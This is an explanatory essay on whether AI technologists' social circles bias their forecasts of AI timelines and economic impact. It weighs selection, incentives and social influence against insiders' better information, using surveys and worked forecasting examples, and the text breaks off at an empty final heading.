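# Do technologists' social circles bias their forecasts of AI's impact and timelines?

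## What the question asks and how a biased forecast would show

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) tend to expect it to improve faster and change society sooner than other people do. Many of them also live, work and talk mostly with others in the field, often in or near San Francisco. This closeness may lead them to expect too much. Another possible explanation is that they know more, because they use new systems before anyone outside their companies does. Governments, investors and students choosing a career have to decide how far to trust these forecasts, and the right answer depends on which explanation is closer to the truth.

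Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its staff and US adults and found a very large difference in outlook. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Those two figures don't show who is mistaken.

### Insiders and outsiders

An insider is someone whose job is to build or study the technology being forecast. An outsider is anyone else who forecasts it, whether an economist, a generalist forecaster or a member of the public. Some insiders are much closer to the leading companies than others. The head of an AI company sees its unreleased models and also has to raise money for them. An engineer there may see much the same models but gives few interviews. A university researcher may know the mathematics as well as either of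 them but learn about a new model only when the public does.

Survey researchers differ on whom they count as technologists. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which covered 2,778 people who had recently published at top AI venues. Researchers from both companies and universities publish at those venues, so a sample like this includes both.

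The Forecasting Research Institute recruited by profession instead. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025, has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. According to the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The industry group's average is therefore not a measure of opinion inside the leading companies. The institute also collected public predictions by company heads, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, and compared them with the panel's median.

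Some of the policy specialists are hard to classify. Staff at Epoch AI and GovAI, two research organisations with people on the panel, do not build the leading models. But many of them study AI full time and very likely know many of the people who build those models.

### Capability, diffusion and impact

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, and one that predicts when they will reach a stated level of ability is called a timeline. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a level they call high-level machine intelligence, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The combined answer gave a 50 percent chance of reaching that level by 2047.

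Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by people and firms. The median LEAP expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. An impact forecast predicts effects on society, such as changes in jobs, growth or health. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the past trend continued.

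Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds, and that transformative economic effects will take decades. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each stage. Large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product that uses them, and individuals who make simple apps with AI are early adopters.

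The difference between capability and impact matters for any comparison of insiders with outsiders, because AI researchers usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast impact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. It cites research on the electrification of US factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. It also cites ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, though gaining users is far from the same as raising output.

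Even among forecasts of capability, wording matters. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date for a 50 percent chance moved from 2047 to 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and the researchers could not explain the 69-year gap. An insider and an outsider who give different dates may therefore not disagree if their questions were worded differently.

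### Why insiders might expect something different

A bubble is only one of at least four possible reasons for an insider and an outsider to answer exactly the same question differently.

Insiders may simply have better information. Staff at an AI company use models before release and see the results of unpublished experiments. An equally skilled professor who has not seen next year's model has less to go on. Some sceptics think this access counts for little. A reader of AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by Narayanan and Kapoor, asked what the basis was for its remark that "there is just as much AI expertise in academia as in industry". Even if the remark is true, equal expertise does not give academics the same access.

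Who chooses to join a group can also skew its opinions, an effect called selection. Someone who expects AI to transform the world has more reason to work in the field than someone who expects it to be useful software. The staff of an AI company could therefore be more bullish about AI than the public even if they never spoke to each other.

Money and status can also bias a forecast, or at least the version people give in public. In the comments under *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), one commenter thought it reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. Another replied that carmakers gain from exaggerating, and that technicians speaking off the record deserve more weight than chief executives.

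The motive need not push towards optimism. In *AI Hype machine*, the blogger jsr6720 quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. They suggest that he had an incentive to talk up scaling (training ever larger models) while OpenAI needed to raise money. He now runs a start-up with much less capital and has begun to talk about the limits of scaling. This argument is only about motive, and Sutskever could have been sincere, or correct, both times.

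Social influence, unlike all of these, occurs when people move towards the views around them without learning anything new about the technology. A social bubble, in the strict sense, is a circle whose members hear mostly one another's views, so their opinions are not independent. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, describes what sounds like one in The Singju Post's *Moonshots 241 w/ Eric Schmidt* (2026), the transcript of a public conversation. He speaks of a "San Francisco Consensus" that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, will arrive within two to three years. He explains that the name fits because "everyone in San Francisco believes this", then adds, "everyone I know, anyway".

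Schmidt had earlier explained the name the other way round. Music Business Worldwide's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* gives his reason as "everyone who believes this is in San Francisco". If everyone in the city holds the belief, something about working there may be persuasive, but if all the believers live there, they may have moved because they already believed it, which would be selection.

An engineer who grows more bullish after a year at an AI company may have learned from the models or adopted colleagues' optimism, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. The consensus may also be looser than Schmidt's phrase implies. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Ten colleagues who all rely on one impressive demonstration have only one piece of evidence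 between them, so their agreement should persuade an outsider less than ten independent judgments would. They could still be right, because the demonstration may be sound.

### What it takes to show bias

A forecaster is biased if their errors are systematically in one direction. The gap between the expectations of Anthropic's staff and those of the US public would look the same if the staff expected too much, if the public expected too little, or if both were wrong. To show bias, one must either compare the forecasts with outcomes or show that something changes forecasts without providing new evidence.

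When outcomes are known, calibration is a natural check. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

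In a hypothetical example, an insider and an outsider forecast ten yes-or-no questions about whether AI will pass some test by a certain date. The insider says 90 percent to each, and the outsider says 40 percent. If eight of the ten events happen, the insider is off by 0.1 eight times and by 0.9 twice, for an average squared error of (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.32 for the outsider.

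| Forecaster | Brier score if 8 of 10 happen | Brier score if 3 of 10 happen |
|---|---|---|
| Insider, 90% each time | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Outsider, 40% each time | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Both columns have the same forecasts, and so the same gap between them, but the different outcomes reverse the ranking. The Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, so detecting bias requires comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened. When eight events happened, the insider's average forecast was 10 points too high and the outsider's was 40 points too low. When three happened, both were too high, the insider's by 60 points and the outsider's by 10.

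Real records are harder to interpret than this. If AI progress speeds up in a given year, many of the ten answers will turn to yes together, so ten questions may amount to little more than one test. The direction of error can also change over time. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026) used US Census Bureau survey data from 2023 to 2026 to compare the AI use that businesses predicted with their actual use. Adoption was at first slower than predicted, then briefly faster, and more recently close to the predictions. Someone who scored the firms only in the early period would have concluded that they overestimate their future AI use.

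A record with very few misses can also be ambiguous, because it can reflect either foresight or confidence intervals that were too wide. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes 352 AI experts who in 2016 gave 90 percent confidence intervals for the dates of AI milestones. At the time of the article, they had been wrong only once, about when AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. Well-calibrated experts should miss about one time in ten.

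Researchers often measure this kind of skill against superforecasters. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team ran a large forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions in the early 2010s. At the end of each year, the team picked roughly the most accurate 2 percent of several thousand volunteers. Usage has since loosened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the criteria vary, and that recent studies often use the term for the pooled forecast of a group of forecasting experts. LEAP includes 60 superforecasters, whom the institute describes as highly accurate in earlier geopolitical tournaments.

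Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting, but most are outsiders to AI. Grace and colleagues describe the ESPAI respondents, by contrast, as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Nobody yet has a track record of forecasting unprecedented events decades away, and Sarma and colleagues caution that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to them.

For long timelines, a demonstrated cause of error may be the only evidence of bias available for many years. Grace and colleagues, for example, randomly gave half of their respondents future dates and asked how likely each milestone was by then. They gave the other half probabilities and asked in what year each milestone would become that likely. For high-level machine intelligence, the group given dates put the 50 percent point 34 years away, and the group given probabilities put it 17 years away.

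The versions were assigned at random, so information, selection and salaries cannot explain the difference. The two averages cannot both be right, and we can know this before the 2050s. To show a similar effect for social circles, a study would have to vary whom forecasters listen to while holding the evidence fixed.

### The main answers

Some critics hold that insiders expect too much of AI because their friends, careers and investments all encourage them to. Others reply that insiders know better, and that outsiders have been slow to see how quickly the technology improves. An intermediate view is that insiders understand the technology but not how it spreads, so they could be right about what a model will do in the laboratory but years too early about its effect on an economy.

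## The case that insiders' circles make them expect too much too soon

Eric Schmidt named the San Francisco Consensus but does not vouch for it. *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025) quotes him as saying that a group of people he works with "have all basically convinced themselves" that the entire world will change in two to six years, or three on average. Schmidt calls this a consensus because they all agree, but adds that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true".

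He and Selina Xu were blunter in an August 2025 New York Times op-ed, which SFist (2025) reports was headlined "Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America". They wrote that the "frenzy" over AGI gave them "pause", mostly because AGI seemed to them the wrong goal for now. That differs from arguing that AGI is further off than people in the Valley think.

Critics who think insiders' predicted dates are too early usually give some mix of three reasons: optimists are more likely to go into AI, people in AI gain from sounding optimistic, and friends and colleagues talk each other into optimism. Any one of these could be true without the other two.

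### Optimists are more likely to enter the field

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, makes the fullest version of the selection argument. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* opens by saying that experts on AI "probably systematically underestimate time to human-level AI", and argues for this in three steps.

The case starts with who chooses to work in AI. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on traits such as general optimism and their understanding of technological history. People who begin with high hopes for AI are more likely to make a career of it, and AI researchers who think human-level intelligence is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. The field would therefore have a surplus of optimists even if nobody in it had learned anything about when human-level AI will arrive.

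The next premise is that forecasts rest on personal judgment. If researchers worked out their dates by an explicit, checkable procedure, the forecaster's temperament wouldn't matter much. The ESPAI surveys suggest they don't. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* shows that the gap between their dates for the automation of every task and of every occupation was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, while the date for tasks moved only 13. Grace and colleagues themselves say that AI researchers are well placed to make "educated guesses".

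Some forecasters have since built explicit models, often by extending a trend in what AI systems can do. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post from January 2026, dismisses many of these models as ad hoc and says other short timelines rest on stories. That seems too harsh to apply to every model, since anyone can check whether a trend has held. But forecasters still have to choose which trend to extend and what level on it counts as AGI, and optimists and pessimists may choose differently.

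The last premise is that the forecasts we hear come disproportionately from people inside the field. AI Impacts points out that sorting people into groups does not create a bias by itself. If every group published forecasts in proportion to its size, the extra optimists inside the field would be balanced by the shortage of them outside it. But 80 percent of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those at AGI researchers in particular.

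Suppose, for example, that 100 people know the same amount about AI. Half expect human-level AI in 20 years and half expect it in 40, so their average forecast is 30 years. Then 30 percent of those who expect it in 20 years join the field, but only 10 percent of the others do.

| Group | Expect 20 years | Expect 40 years | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 30 years |
| Joined the field | 15 | 5 | 25 years |
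| Stayed out | 35 | 45 | 31.25 years |

The insiders' average is five years earlier than the overall average, though nobody reasoned badly or changed their mind. The outsiders' average is only 1.25 years later than the overall average, because there are four times as many outsiders. This is why AI Impacts says most of the bias is in the smaller group. If insiders supplied 80 percent of published forecasts, the average published forecast would be 26.25 years.

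The filter can also work more than once. Suppose some of the insiders go on to join AGI companies, and those who expect 20 years are again three times as likely to do so. The average forecast at the companies would be 22 years. Moving to San Francisco could be another such filter.

### How large the selection effect might be

AI Impacts used a collection of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. For each statement, it recorded the first year in which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for statements made since 2000: 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. AGI researchers thus expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers,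 who expected it five decades earlier than the remaining group.

This order fits the selection argument, but the dataset is tiny. It has 13 statements from AGI researchers since 2000, 16 from other AI researchers, and six each from futurists and others. People made them over at least 12 years, so some had seen much more progress than others when they spoke. By contrast, a separate survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, suggested that computer scientists and other academics did not differ much in their forecasts, although AI Impacts had not looked at it in detail.

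AI Impacts also concedes that it is hard to rule out that AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner because they understood the problem better. This explanation is a little less convincing because futurists, who weren't building anything, gave about the same dates. But this comparison rests on only six statements, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

AI Impacts' conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. It first argues that the selection bias is at most as large as the gaps between the groups, but then treats that upper bound as an estimate and concludes that predictions are probably too early "by roughly decades". In the example above, a threefold difference in who joins opens a gap of only about six years between insiders and outsiders. A gap of 18 years would require 95 percent of the people who expect 20 years to join, and only 5 percent of those who expect 40. Real opinions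 vary much more widely than 20 to 40 years, so milder sorting could produce a large gap, but it would still have to be fairly strong.

A deeper problem is that people may have joined the field because they had noticed early signs that the technology worked. Suppose that the half who expected human-level AI in 20 years had seen such signs, that the other half had missed them, and that it does arrive in 20 years. The same people join, and every figure in the table stays the same, but the insiders' average is five years too late and the outsiders' is more than 11 years too late. Selection would then have made the field more accurate than the public. The example shows insiders to be biased only because it assumes that everyone is equally informed, and whether that is true is most of what the two sides disagree about.

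### What insiders gain from short timelines

In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor wrote an essay that called short timelines a scam. Taylor's main claim was that active pressures distort the discussion in favour of early dates. Money and status might be two of these pressures. A company that promises human-level AI in five years can raise more money than one that promises it in fifty, and employees with equity get richer if investors believe the promise. A researcher whose work might lead to AGI also has more status than one who is improving office software.

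None of this requires anyone to lie. Taylor compared the situation to a pyramid scheme, which works the same way whether or not the person running it admits to himself what it is. Taylor also worried about secrecy. Some people who expected AGI soon thought it dangerous to publish their reasons, because a correct account of what was missing might help someone build it. They may have been right, but outsiders can't check reasons that are kept secret.

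The sums of money are now far larger than in 2019. Pariser, in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, describes a talk by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, at a conference for AI insiders in Berkeley. Clark said he was afraid of what was coming, and the first questioner asked why he was building it. Pariser found Clark sincere but was bothered by the roughly $100 billion he thought Anthropic would have to raise, since people who invest that much generally get what they want.

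Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Taylor in the comments under the essay. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines, for about the reasons Taylor gave. But he said most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of the people Taylor criticised were AI professors. If they hadn't taken their dates from industry, industry's bias hardly mattered. He also thought the case was one-sided. He said you could list everything that might push Americans towards the Democratic Party and learn little about the party unless you also asked what pushes people towards the Republicans.

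Both points have some force, but nonprofits have incentives too. Another participant in the discussion observed that a technology with great promise and great dangers helps promote think tanks and universities, because governments will want their advice. Forecasters also had incentives to give late dates. Older researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much, and in 2019 a long timeline was more respectable. It's hard to say whether these incentives pushed forecasts earlier or later on balance. One participant who had been sceptical of the hype came back six years later to say that the boosters, whatever their motives, had been right that people underrated AI.

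Salary and shares do not easily explain Alexander's own forecast, since he doesn't work for an AI company. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from 2026, he gives a 50 percent chance that it will take less than four years to get from AI able to handle nine in ten office jobs to AI that clearly outclasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. But he lives in the San Francisco Bay Area and knows many people in AI, so his case does less to answer the worry about social circles.

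The incentive argument is more persuasive about what executives say in public than about what their staff believe, and even executives don't always follow the script. The same week as Schmidt and Xu's op-ed, Sam Altman told reporters that investors were probably "overexcited" about AI. (He compared it to the dot-com bubble, and added that the internet had turned out to be a big deal.)

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record. In June 2026, Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that when asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them said they had no idea, and that there might not be many jobs left. Sun describes a "quiet consensus" in the industry, shared by libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics, that AI will displace large numbers of workers within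 a few years. The researchers seem to believe this, since they say it even off the record, when they have nothing to sell. It is still unclear whether they are right, and whether they came to believe it separately or from each other.

### Living, partying and reading together

Members of San Francisco's AI scene have plenty of chances to influence each other. Longreads (2026) summarises the reporting of Viola Zhou, who spent six months among Chinese AI researchers in Silicon Valley and briefly shared a house with some of them. One researcher told Zhou that "everything else has become irrelevant", and another said that other things were "just not as cool". Neither remark is a forecast, but people this absorbed in AI probably spend little time with anyone who thinks it is overrated.

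Many of the scene's events take place at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. The blogger nomagicpill's *LessOnline 2026* describes a gathering there where staff from leading AI companies had dinner with founders of start-ups and hedge funds, and AI was never "further than five feet away". According to nomagicpill, many people who weren't already "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously, became so at the event through conversation and "osmosis of ideas and general sentiments".

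This is about as direct as first-hand evidence of social influence gets. Still, nomagicpill adds that the "straight lines", meaning the trends in AI progress, had held since the previous year's event and that this "also helped a bit", so the guests also had some new evidence. Another conversation that weekend was about persuading friends to move within walking distance of each other, which would make the circle even more close-knit.

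Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave the clearest sign that the San Francisco AI scene's expectations differ from those of other experts. In October 2025 he said on a podcast that AGI was about a decade away. Schwarz, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, quotes him as calling his timelines "about 5-10X pessimistic" by the standards of "your neighborhood SF AI house party". Karpathy still considered himself an optimist compared with AI's sceptics.

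In most places, a ten-year forecast would have seemed bold. Fortune (2025) reports that after the interview, John Coogan, a technology podcast host, said the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". The head of a company wrote that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on the interview, takes Karpathy's multiple literally. If his ten-year timeline is five to ten times as long as the one at the house parties, the guests must expect AGI in one or two years. "Those house parties must be crazy," the commentary remarks. Either Karpathy was exaggerating or the guests at these parties have unusual views. Pariser found less extreme views at the Berkeley conference, which drew about 350 people. Most people there expected progress to accelerate but thought that AI able to improve itself was still some way off,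 "possibly just a few years, possibly much longer". Even the team behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, was not confident that AI would contribute 1 percent of GDP by 2028.

A circle like this can drift towards early dates without anyone applying pressure. "AGI in two years" is a better story than "AGI in the 2080s", so people repeat it more often, and newcomers hear a skewed sample of opinion. Many who repeat it can give a sensible reason, but they may have picked that up from the circle too. Someone who comes to think that AI will be ordinary software also has less reason to attend the next conference, and may move away or just tire of arguing. As such people leave, the average opinion shifts towards earlier dates even if no one who stays changes their mind.

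It is hard to establish how often doubters leave or go quiet, but some do speak up. Many people who expect AGI soon read the Effective Altruism Forum, yet it has a post titled *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. In the comments, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

Sun's remark about "very insular communities" concerns what their members want from AI, not when they expect it. Sun says that many AI researchers in San Francisco look forward to a universal basic income and endless leisure, and don't realise that most Americans want to work. Sun also reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. That may discourage people from urging caution, but it doesn't obviously discourage long timelines. Many people who get called doomers are worried because they expect powerful AI very soon.

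The best objection to the social argument is that many insiders hear from their critics. At the conference Pariser attended, Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, shared a session with *AI 2027*'s lead author. They agreed that AI might advance quickly in the short term and that there is a large gap between progress in a lab and use in the real world. They disagreed about whether AI would soon begin to improve itself. At another session, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that intelligence alone would not be enough for an AI to take over the world. A group that invites its best-known opponents is not sealed off from criticism, though two days of debate don't show what its members hear during the rest of the year.

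Insiders' experience may mislead them more than their friends do. A senior official at the conference said that AI models now wrote 90 percent of the code at one leading company. Another person told Pariser that this was a poor guide to other workplaces. The tasks are well specified, and the company's staff know best how to adapt a model to them. People who watch AI transform their office may therefore underestimate how hard it will be to use elsewhere. That would be an honest mistake, and it would affect forecasts of diffusion and impact more than forecasts of capability.

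It is also hard to escape a circle's influence by disagreeing with it. At Harvard in December 2025, Schmidt talked about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI learns on its own. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reports that he estimated it was four years away. The Sociable quotes him explaining that "the San Francisco people" would say two years, and "I double that to four". Schmidt is therefore more cautious than his friends, but if he only doubled their estimate, his forecast adds no information to theirs, and he would presumably have said ten years if they had said five.

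### What this view predicts

If insiders' circles make them expect too much, their forecasts should have been too high on questions that are now settled. People closer to those circles should also have made larger errors, with staff at AGI companies overshooting by more than university researchers.

The three mechanisms would also produce different patterns in forecasts. If selection is the cause, new recruits should have short timelines on their first day, and a year at the company should change them little. If incentives are the cause, public forecasts should give earlier dates than anonymous ones, and people should forecast later dates after they leave and sell their shares.

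If insiders' social circles influence their forecasts, people's forecasts should change after they join the circle, even if they get no access to unreleased models. People who arrived for an unrelated reason would be a good test. In *Please Scan Me*, Moller describes moving from Connecticut to San Francisco in September 2025 because a boyfriend, a physicist, had taken a job at an AI safety company. Moller found a city where "everyone seems to be building the future". Someone like this goes to the same parties as AI researchers but hasn't chosen the field and has no inside knowledge of the models. If the partners and housemates of AI researchers shortened their timelines by as much as the researchers did, it would be hard to attribute the change to expertise.

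The strongest evidence against this view would be a record of insiders expecting too little. *The case for AGI by 2030* says that the researchers in the ESPAI surveys did expect too little, and that in 2023 they were too pessimistic even about AI's ability to write simple Python code. A defender could reply that most researchers who publish at AI conferences aren't part of San Francisco's social scene. That is fair, but it narrows the claim to a much smaller group, whose forecasts would then have to be scored separately.

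## The case that insiders know better, at least about the technology

People who live and work among AI researchers hear a lot of opinion, but they also learn facts before the public does. An engineer who has spent a month with an unreleased model may expect a lot from next year's products because they have, in effect, already used one. If this early access is the main reason insiders forecast early dates for AI advances, then outsiders' expectations are wrong.

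Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, because they think technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. But they also think that knowing what a model will be able to do is little help in predicting how soon hospitals, law firms and factories will change.

### What insiders see first

Staff at AI companies try models before release and know how large the next training run will be, which is often a trade secret. When they forecast the coming year, they are therefore partly describing something that already exists.

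If a company finishes each model six months before release, an outsider who extends the same trend as an insider will be six months behind without having made any mistake. That lag matters a great deal for a question about next year but hardly at all for one about 2047. So private information is a good reason to trust insiders about the next few models but a weak reason to trust their long timelines, unless they have seen something that changes the trend.

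One such change would be AI that does much of the work of AI research. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy worried that companies might use AI almost entirely for this purpose. The change would then build up inside the companies for a few years before everyone else suddenly felt it. Narayanan told her that his views would change substantially if company records showed AI systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. The two disagree about what is likely to happen inside the companies, but both think it would be worth knowing.

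Outsiders also miss things that companies announce openly. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* describes what happened in December 2024 when OpenAI announced o3, a model with startling gains on some very hard technical tests. The writer's social media feed was "freaking out", but most big news sites didn't mention it. The next day, headlines in the New York Times, Wired, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg suggested that AI progress was slowing down. People in AI circles heard about o3 from friends, which is one way a close-knit group can make its members better informed.

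In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) gives a related reason to listen to insiders. Many well-informed people, including AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records, take seriously the idea that AI will soon improve itself, far surpass humans and transform the world. Williams points out that each part of that idea combines a claim about the direction of change with a claim about its speed and scale. An insider with access to unreleased models might have good evidence of the direction and still be wrong about the timing by several years.

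Access doesn't guarantee good forecasts. jsr6720 quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that industry leaders "don't have a good track record of predicting AI developments", although Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found company leaders only slightly too optimistic about the previous 18 months. Insiders may also share a blind spot about the technology itself. Even someone who knows exactly what every company is training may not know whether the current approach will stop producing progress. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say AI researchers have tended to herd around popular ideas, and that the field sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades.

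### Outsiders have bubbles too

Many people outside AI also hear mostly from people who share their views. A lawyer whose colleagues all expect to practise law for another thirty years may have heard no more independent opinions than a guest at an AI house party. The lawyer is also less likely to notice, because assuming that the future will resemble the present doesn't feel like making a forecast, and nobody has to defend it.

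Expecting a slow transition can also be comforting. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to being one of them. Critics make the same kind of argument about insiders' salaries. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that people can be right about something they have a motive to believe.

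The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the burden of proof should have shifted. It once made sense to assume that AI couldn't do a task until somebody showed that it could. After so many successes, theahura wants to hear a reason why AI could not do the next one. Those successes are evidence, but they are better evidence about similar tasks than about very different ones.

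Good forecasting habits can make outsiders' caution worse. In geopolitics, it helps to start with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Most governments survive most years, so a forecaster who predicts that a government will survive the year will usually be right, even without knowing anything else about the country. Forecasters also have many past elections and wars to count. AI has few close precedents, and the most obvious one is the history of overpromising in the field, which encourages people to discount new promises.

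This habit is most dangerous when something grows exponentially, meaning it multiplies by the same factor in every period. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled every six months, from 15 minutes a year ago to one hour now. One forecaster assumes that the length will keep growing by 45 minutes a year, and another assumes that it will keep doubling.

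| Time from now | Adding 45 minutes a year | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 months | about 1 hour 22 minutes | 2 hours |
| 1 year | 1 hour 45 minutes | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 2 hours 30 minutes | 16 hours |

The forecaster who assumes a gain of 45 minutes a year expects AI to reach 16 hours in 20 years, while the one who assumes repeated doubling expects it in two years. But after six months their forecasts still differ by less than 40 minutes, so the cautious forecaster would have little warning that their forecast was badly wrong.

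Counting past cases doesn't help much. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next try after n failures in a row. If AI has failed to reach 16 hours in each of the past ten years, then by this rule its chance of getting there is 1 in 12 next year and 2 in 13, or about 15 percent, within two years. Someone who trusts the doubling would be almost certain that it will happen by then.

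The doubling is an assumption too. If it slowed to once a year, AI would reach 16 hours in four years, so the forecaster who relied on the faster trend would be two years early and the cautious one 16 years late. But if progress stopped at four hours, the cautious forecast for two years from now would be much closer. A lot depends on how long the trend lasts, and insiders may have useful evidence about that. Superforecasters can also extend an exponential trend. The example shows how a sensible habit can fail, but not how many outsiders have made this mistake.

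### From invention to reorganised work

Base rates may work much better for the spread of a technology than for its invention. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on one themselves: it took several decades to build useful applications of electricity, computers and the internet and get people to adopt them. They don't think AI is a minor technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that their view could count as sceptical "only in the Silicon Valley bubble", and that their expectations for AI's effect on labour seem to be at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study it.

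An AI researcher sees only the first stage of their framework, invention, up close. The later stages are building products, getting people to use them, and changing organisations and laws to suit them. These depend on customers, managers and regulators, about whom the researcher may know no more than anyone else.

A model can do well on a test without being a good product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam puts too much weight on legal knowledge and too little on the skills lawyers need in practice. They think AI researchers pay so much attention to tests like this that they consistently overestimate AI's real-world impact.

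Reliability is another problem. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a large machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) considered an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) with 70 percent accuracy. If it always succeeds at the same seven tasks out of ten, a company can safely hand over those seven. If it instead has a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, it will get through ten in a row only about 3 percent of the time. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

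Inside knowledge can even mislead. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a signal that comes too late to warn the doctor. Someone who had seen only the internal results would have judged the tool more confidently and less accurately than an outsider.

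Even a product that works may get little use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. A company that counts its users could easily overestimate how much work has changed.

The last stage tends to be the slowest. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Some organisations hardly change at all. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

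Software engineering is a good test of this argument because programmers adopted AI quickly. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. He thinks writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. If AI makes that third ten times faster, the whole job still takes 70 percent as long (2/3 + 1/30), so an engineer gets about 1.4 times as much done. An insider could be right about the tenfold speed-up and still expect far too much from it. The calculation assumes that AI won't also speed up the other two thirds, which is much harder to know.

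Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, may be the best single example of someone who foresaw the technology but not its effects. In 2021 he wrote an essay predicting what AI would be like in each year up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that those about society were, overall, not even in the right direction. They are hardly neutral judges, but Kokotajlo conceded the point. Still, he is only one forecaster, and people remember the essay because so much of it came true.

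### The certainty trough

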